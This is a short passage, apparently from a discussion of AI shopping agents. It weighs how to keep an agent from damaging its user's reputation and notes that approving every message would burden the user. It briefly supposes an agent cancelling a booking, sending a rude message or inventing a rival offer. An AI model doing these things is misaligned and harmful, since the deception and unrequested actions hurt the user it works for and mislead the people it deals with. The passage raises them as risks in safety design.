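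Reputation has no such default. An agent can damage it by canceling a booking, sending a rude message or inventing a rival offer, all of which use abilities the agent needs for ordinary shopping. Allowing only approved messages would prevent the rude ones, but the user would have to write or read every message the agent sent.
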